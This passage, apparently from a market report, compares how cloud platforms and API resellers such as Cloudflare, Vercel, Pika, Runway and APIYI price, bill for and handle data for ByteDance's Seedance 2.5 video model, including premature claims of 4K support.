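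Cloudflare may have published the page before or after the model started working. But it had less reason to exaggerate than Wizstar or Bidnex, because its listing doesn't claim to be early.

### What it cost

Cloudflare did not publish a price for Seedance 2.5 in its documentation, and the late-August version of the model's page had no price line. For Seedance 2.0, Cloudflare told developers to look for the price in the dashboard, the control panel they see after signing in.

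Under Cloudflare's general billing rules, developers would likely pay the provider's price without a markup, plus a 5% fee when they buy credits, so $100 of credits costs $105. Cloudflare has billed this way since August 2025, when it introduced a test version of the billing system in *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* and promised providers' current list prices plus a transaction fee.

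Adding 5% to the BytePlus rates that CometAPI quotes gives $11.235 per million tokens, or $6.72 with video input.

| No video input | BytePlus list price | Estimated cost through Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at 480p | $0.51 | $0.54 |
| 5 seconds at 720p | $1.16 | $1.21 |
| 30 seconds at 480p | $3.08 | $3.24 |
| 30 seconds at 720p | $6.93 | $7.28 |

The fee is small, but a developer who pays with Cloudflare's credits also gives up any discount available elsewhere. APIYI charged $5.37 for 30 seconds of 720p video in late August, about a quarter less than the estimate for Cloudflare.

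In return, developers get a single bill and can set a spending limit for each user or model. Cloudflare blocks further requests once the limit is reached. If a faulty program started requesting videos in a loop, a limit of $200 a day would allow only 28 half-minute clips at 720p.

Since September, Cloudflare's monthly invoices have shown one total for each model and no longer list the number of tokens or the price per token. A developer who sends requests both with and without video input cannot tell from the invoice alone whether each was charged at the right rate.

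### Who receives the prompts and files

Cloudflare forwards requests for Seedance 2.5 to ByteDance. Under Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms*, last updated on 9 June 2026, a customer who uses an outside model through AI Gateway directs Cloudflare to send the necessary data to the model's provider. Cloudflare's security commitments and its data processing addendum, the contract that governs how it handles personal data for customers, do not apply to the provider's service.

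If a German advertising agency uploads pictures of an unreleased product through Cloudflare, the pictures probably go to BytePlus's Asia-Pacific region, where BytePlus handles video requests. The agency has to read ByteDance's policies to find out how long ByteDance keeps the pictures or what else it may do with them.

Cloudflare may also keep a copy, because AI Gateway stores the full request and response in the developer's logs unless the developer turns this off. Cloudflare says it does not use customers' content to train generative AI unless they agree, but this promise covers only Cloudflare's own use.

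Cloudflare also has a "zero data retention" option, which sends requests to versions of a provider's service that do not keep prompts or responses. Only some providers support it, and Cloudflare sends requests to the others through their ordinary service even when the option is on. A developer therefore has to check whether ByteDance supports the option before relying on it.

A customer who uses a model in the catalog is subject to Cloudflare's rules and also accepts the model provider's terms, including any limits on what people may generate. If Cloudflare suspects a violation of the provider's terms, it can immediately suspend its own services to the customer. The clause is not limited to AI services, so a customer that also relies on Cloudflare to keep its website online could lose that service as well as access to Seedance 2.5.

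Cloudflare accepts no liability for the models and does not promise to cover customers' legal costs. If a Hollywood studio sued a developer over a video made with Seedance 2.5, the developer could not expect Cloudflare to pay for the defence or the damages.

Adobe, which offers Seedance 2.0 in its Firefly video tool, tells users more directly where their files go. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance*, users see a notice about the outside model the first time they select it and must click OK to continue. Cloudflare sells to developers, so people using a website built on its gateway may not learn that ByteDance receives their files unless the developer tells them.

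## Vercel, Pika and the API resellers: how much a middleman adds

Published prices show how much several companies that sell Seedance 2.5 to developers add to ByteDance's price. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, charged $10.70 per million tokens, the same as ByteDance's BytePlus. The AI video company Pika added 5% and the reseller Segmind 5.3%, or about six cents on a five-second clip at 720p. Some other sellers added between 18% and 47%.

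Pika also ran a discount with BytePlus, the clearest evidence that ByteDance promotes the model through outside companies. APIYI, a reseller that seems to get it from ByteDance's Chinese cloud, changed its price twice within three days of launching the model.

### What each seller charges

A five-second clip at 720p uses 108,000 tokens. It costs $1.21 at Pika's rate of $11.235 per million tokens and $1.22 at Segmind's rate of $11.263.

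Vercel listed its $10.70 rate on 7 August, the day the API opened, and had not changed it by 21 September. Its policy is to charge the provider's list price, so its figure supports the BytePlus rate that CometAPI quotes. CometAPI bills its customers by the second, at almost exactly the list price.

Three more sellers charge by the second. Apiframe's *Seedance 2.5 API pricing compared* gives its price as $0.29 in August, and the reseller Muapi advertises $0.34 in *Seedance 2.5 API*. Runway, which makes its own video models, bills in credits worth one cent each, and its *API Pricing & Costs* listed Seedance 2.5 at 30 credits ($0.30) a second in late November.

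| Seller | Published price | 5 seconds at 720p | Above list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| BytePlus | $10.70 per million tokens | $1.16 | – |
| Vercel | $10.70 per million tokens | $1.16 | 0% |
| CometAPI | $0.231 per second | $1.16 | 0% |
| Pika | $11.235 per million tokens | $1.21 | 5% |
| Segmind | $11.263 per million tokens | $1.22 | 5.3% |
| APIYI, from 31 August | $12.60 per million tokens | $1.36 | 18% |
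| Apiframe | $0.29 per second | $1.45 | 25% |
| Runway | $0.30 per second | $1.50 | 30% |
| Muapi | $0.34 per second | $1.70 | 47% |

Runway's price is three months newer than most of the others, but the comparison is probably fair. Pika still charged $11.235 in November, which suggests that BytePlus had not changed its list price.

Segmind gives two prices for the same clip. Its calculator shows $1.227, which includes the extra frame Segmind counts in every video. Its tables show $1.19, which is lower than its token rate would give and may be left over from an older rate.

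Runway's markup depends heavily on what the customer orders. This table compares Runway's prices with BytePlus's list prices. Two of the BytePlus prices are estimates based on what other sellers charge.

| Model and resolution | Runway, per second | BytePlus, per second | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, 480p | $0.20 | $0.103 | 95% |
| Seedance 2.5, 720p | $0.30 | $0.231 | 30% |
| Seedance 2.5, 1080p | $0.68 | $0.569 (estimate) | 20% |
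| Seedance 2.0, 720p | $0.30 | $0.151 (estimate) | 98% |

Runway charges the same for Seedance 2.5 as for the older model at 720p, although ByteDance charges about 50% more for 2.5. Runway customers therefore don't save money by choosing the older model at that resolution.

Editing is also expensive at Runway. It charges the full rate for the new video and half the rate for the original footage, so editing a 30-second clip at 720p costs $13.50, 63% more than at BytePlus.

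### How sellers earn money on small markups

If Pika pays list price, it makes about six cents on a five-second clip before staff costs and card fees. It would have to sell more than 17,000 clips, or about 24 hours of video, to make $1,000.

Vercel does not add even the six cents. It promises "no markup and no platform fee on tokens" in *AI Gateway Pricing*. But it charges for some extras and lists payment fees separately, so the total bill may be slightly above list price.

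Vercel earns little from video through its paid extras. CostBench's *All Vercel AI SDK Plans & Pricing* lists a price of $0.10 per 1,000 successful requests for a tool that lets a team restrict which AI providers its members use. A thousand five-second clips would cost the team $1,156, so the tool would add less than 0.01% to the bill. Vercel more likely benefits because developers who use its gateway also pay it to host their apps.

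Resellers could also profit from ByteDance discounts. A seller with a 10% discount could charge list price and keep 12 cents on every five-second clip. CometAPI may get such a discount, since it has no obvious reason to resell the model at cost, but neither it nor Vercel discloses what it pays.

Apiframe defends its higher price by arguing that developers who use a cheaper seller need another key, request format and invoice when they want a different model, while Apiframe offers more than 70 models through one account. This convenience is worth something to a small company that switches between models, but a company that generates thousands of clips with Seedance 2.5 alone could save a fifth of its bill by using Vercel.

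Subscriptions are more profitable. Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* compares the cheapest plans that include the model at Dreamina, Runway, OpenArt, Magnific and Higgsfield. An eight-second 1080p clip costs between $6.27 and $13.06 on those plans, compared with about $4.55 at BytePlus's estimated list price and $4.78 through Pika's API. Higgsfield may have chosen plans that make it look better than its competitors, but even the lowest figure is 38% above the estimated list price.

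PixVerse, another AI video site, uses Seedance 2.5 to sell more expensive memberships by offering it only to Pro, Premium and Ultra members. *Charging for outcomes not compute*, by the investment research firm Sacra, explains that combining a monthly fee with credits keeps prices easy to understand and gives a company like Runway room to cover expensive computing and the fees it owes for other companies' models.

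### Pika sells a competitor's model

Pika makes its own video models, so ByteDance is both its competitor and its supplier. On its developer site, Pika sells Seedance 2.5, three versions of Seedance 2.0, four of ByteDance's image models and an audio model.

Runway does the same on a larger scale. It sells Seedance alongside Kling, Wan, Google's Veo and its own Gen-4.5. Runway charges 12 credits a second for Gen-4.5 and 30 for Seedance 2.5. Both companies would presumably rather earn a small margin on a rival's model than lose the customer to another site.

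Pika may have had Seedance 2.5 before most outside companies. On 30 July, DoNews reported that Pika and other overseas platforms would get it the next day, at the same time as ByteDance's own apps and a week before developers in general.

The report was right about the release date and the API, which makes its claim about Pika more believable. But that claim is a prediction, and there is no good evidence that Pika's customers could use the model on 31 July. The earliest confirmed date for the model on Pika's developer site is 23 August. Early access would have been technically easy, because ByteDance had been testing the model with businesses around the world since June.

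The evidence for the discount is much better. In August, Pika offered 24% off 1080p Seedance 2.5 video until 16 September and described the offer as "run in partnership with BytePlus". BytePlus could easily have objected if this were untrue.

Pika and BytePlus may have set the discount at 20% off BytePlus's list price. Pika's normal 1080p rate, which it showed again in November after the offer had ended, is $12.285 per million tokens, 5% more than BytePlus's probable list price of $11.70. The promotional rate was $9.36, exactly 20% less than $11.70. For requests with video input, the promotional rate was $5.60, also exactly 20% below BytePlus's probable $7.00.

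| 1080p, no video input | Per million tokens | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pika's normal price | $12.285 | $2.99 |
| BytePlus's probable list price | $11.70 | $2.84 |
| Pika's promotional price | $9.36 | $2.27 |

The simplest explanation is that BytePlus cut its price by 20% and Pika gave up its 5% markup. If Pika had paid full price, it would have lost about $3.40 on each 30-second clip, four times what it normally earned.

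The discount applied only to 1080p, which ByteDance had not offered when the API opened. BytePlus probably wanted developers to try the new resolution and paid for the discount through a company that already had them as customers.

### APIYI's three prices

APIYI opened Seedance 2.5 to its customers on 28 August. APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 is live* (2026) listed a price of $0.90 for five seconds at 720p, about the same as it charged for Seedance 2.0. Two days later APIYI raised the price to $1.35, and the next day it raised it again, to $1.37, as APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 and the 2.0 family share the SeeDance2 group* (2026) announced.

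All three prices can be reproduced from ByteDance's list prices in China, which are 46 yuan per million tokens for Seedance 2.0 and 70 yuan for Seedance 2.5.

| Date | Calculation | Per million tokens | 5 seconds at 720p | 30 seconds at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 46 × 0.18 | $8.28 | $0.90 | $5.37 |
| 30 August | 46 × 0.27 | $12.42 | $1.35 | $8.06 |
| 31 August | 70 × 0.18 | $12.60 | $1.37 | $8.18 |

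APIYI published the multipliers for the last two prices and the resulting token rates. The first calculation is an inference, but it matches the price to a hundredth of a cent when the extra frame is included.

APIYI blamed its late launch on the work of adapting to the new billing rules, but it seems to have first billed Seedance 2.5 at the old model's rate. On 30 August it raised its multiplier by half to make up the difference, and on 31 August it switched to the correct Chinese list price and restored the usual multiplier.

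For two days in August, APIYI sold Seedance 2.5 for 23% less than BytePlus's list price. This was probably a mistake or a very short introductory offer rather than a supplier's discount, so it is weak evidence that small buyers such as Wizstar could get the model below list price.

When APIYI raised its price, it said the increase matched the gap between ByteDance's list prices and was not its own markup. That is a fair description of the increase, since the list prices are 46 and 70 yuan, a ratio of about 1.5. But APIYI's final price did include a markup of 23% over the Chinese list price of 70 yuan ($10.27 at the April exchange rate used by CnTechPost).

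The changes also disrupted customers' software. On 30 August APIYI moved Seedance 2.5 into a separate billing group, and requests failed unless customers enabled that group for their API key. APIYI promised to announce any further change in advance, then moved the model back less than 24 hours later.

Default settings can cost customers more than any of these markups. If an APIYI customer doesn't specify a length for Seedance 2.5, the model sets it, and in a test it produced a ten-second video. The older model defaults to five seconds, so a developer who changes only the model's name could pay for twice as much video. Vercel's software stops waiting for a video after five minutes unless the developer changes the limit, which makes it easier to resubmit a job that is still running and pay twice.

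### What model names reveal about suppliers

ByteDance uses "doubao" in the model's ID on Volcano Engine and "dreamina" on BytePlus, so the name a seller uses can suggest which cloud supplies the seller.

| Seller | Name for Seedance 2.5 | Likely supplier |
|---|---|---|
| APIYI | doubao-seedance-2-5-260628 | Volcano Engine |
| AIsa | dreamina-seedance-2-5 | BytePlus |
| CometAPI | seedance-2-5 | Unclear |
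| Vercel | bytedance/seedance-2.5 | Unclear |
| Pika | bytedance/seedance-2.5/text-to-video | BytePlus, judging by the promotion |

The reseller AIsa's *dreamina-seedance-2-5* page also uses sample pictures, video and audio from a BytePlus server in Southeast Asia. There is a similar second clue for APIYI, which sets its prices as multiples of the yuan rates and refers to Volcano Engine to explain them.

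A name is still only a hint of who the supplier is, because a reseller can accept one name from its customers and send a different one to its supplier, as CometAPI must do if it buys from BytePlus. APIYI may also have more than one supplier, or buy from another reseller. When a customer's key is set up incorrectly, APIYI returns the error "no available channel", in which "channel" could mean one of several suppliers.

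Buying in China to sell abroad saves little at list prices, because BytePlus charges only about 4% more than Volcano Engine at the April exchange rate. APIYI may have other reasons to use the Chinese cloud, such as an existing account or a discount.

None of this shows whether ByteDance has authorised APIYI to resell the model. APIYI said its delay in August was "not a qualification or review issue", but that is its own account. A customer who needs to know would have to ask for a contract or check with ByteDance. Pika's public promotion with BytePlus is much stronger evidence of a business relationship than a model name.

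### Sellers that advertised 4K too early

Vercel's description of Seedance 2.5 became less accurate after the launch. On 7 August Vercel accepted two resolutions, 480p and 720p, and did not mention 4K. By 21 September it was advertising "native 4K", but its list of settings stopped at 1080p, which has a quarter of the pixels of 4K. It was also advertising 10-bit colour, which stores finer differences between shades.

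Vercel also recommended the model for "Native 4K Delivery" and answered "Yes" to the question of whether it was really 4K. ByteDance had not yet announced a 4K version, and its API would not offer one to everyone until 16 November. A studio that chose the model for 4K would have found out that it was unavailable when it tried to order a video.

Vercel probably took the 4K claim from reports of ByteDance's preview on 23 June. That morning, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported from the event that native 4K was an upgrade to Seedance 2.0 (*字节Seedance 2.5预计七月初正式上线*, 2026). An English-language report from the same day attributed it to Seedance 2.5. ByteDance did not include 4K among the model's highlights when it released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July.

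Vercel also wrote that users could supply up to 50 references "across images and videos". But its own limits are 30 images and ten videos, and the remaining ten references are audio clips.

Before the release, Muapi promised Seedance 2.5 on a preview page at up to 4K for $0.60 a second. It also advertised a "Spicy" version, which ByteDance had not announced, with "reduced content-safety filtering". Since the model is closed, Muapi could relax its own checks but presumably not those on ByteDance's servers.

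Once Muapi had the model, it corrected the resolution. It now lists 1080p as the highest native setting and offers 4K by upscaling, in which separate software enlarges a finished video. It says it offers 72 "variants" of Seedance 2.5, but it counts the same function at a different resolution as a separate variant.

Other sellers were more careful. APIYI said in August that there was no 4K, and CometAPI told customers not to budget for 1080p or 4K until it listed them.

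### Who added 4K in November

Pika and Runway both added real 4K soon after ByteDance opened it to all API customers, Pika by 22 November and Runway by 23 November. Segmind did not offer it on 6 November, when ByteDance had not yet opened it to ordinary API customers like Segmind.

| Seedance 2.5 in 4K | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pika | $5.03 | $30.15 |
| Runway | $5.50 | $33.00 |

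These prices suggest that ByteDance charges less for 4K on Seedance 2.5 than its Seedance 2.0 pricing would imply. Applying Seedance 2.0's 4K reduction to Seedance 2.5 gives about $1.19 a second, but Pika charges only $1.005. If Pika adds its usual 5%, BytePlus charges about $0.96.

Pika charges less than half as much per token for 4K as for 720p, but a 4K video uses nine times as many tokens, so it costs about four times as much. Pika warns customers about this because the token rates alone make 4K look cheaper.

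Using drafts affects the bill more than the choice between the two sellers. At Pika, a user can generate a five-second draft at 480p for $0.54 and has seven days to turn it into a 4K video for the full 4K price, charged in addition to the draft. Three drafts and one final version cost $6.65, while four attempts in 4K would cost about $20. Runway also offers drafts, but its price page only describes turning them into 1080p video.

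According to 凤凰网, ByteDance's 4K version also supports 10-bit colour, which is useful to studios that adjust colours after filming. It is unclear whether customers of either seller receive it. Runway sells 10-bit formats for an extra 20 to 40 credits a second, but only with its own Gen-4.5 and Aleph 2.0 models.
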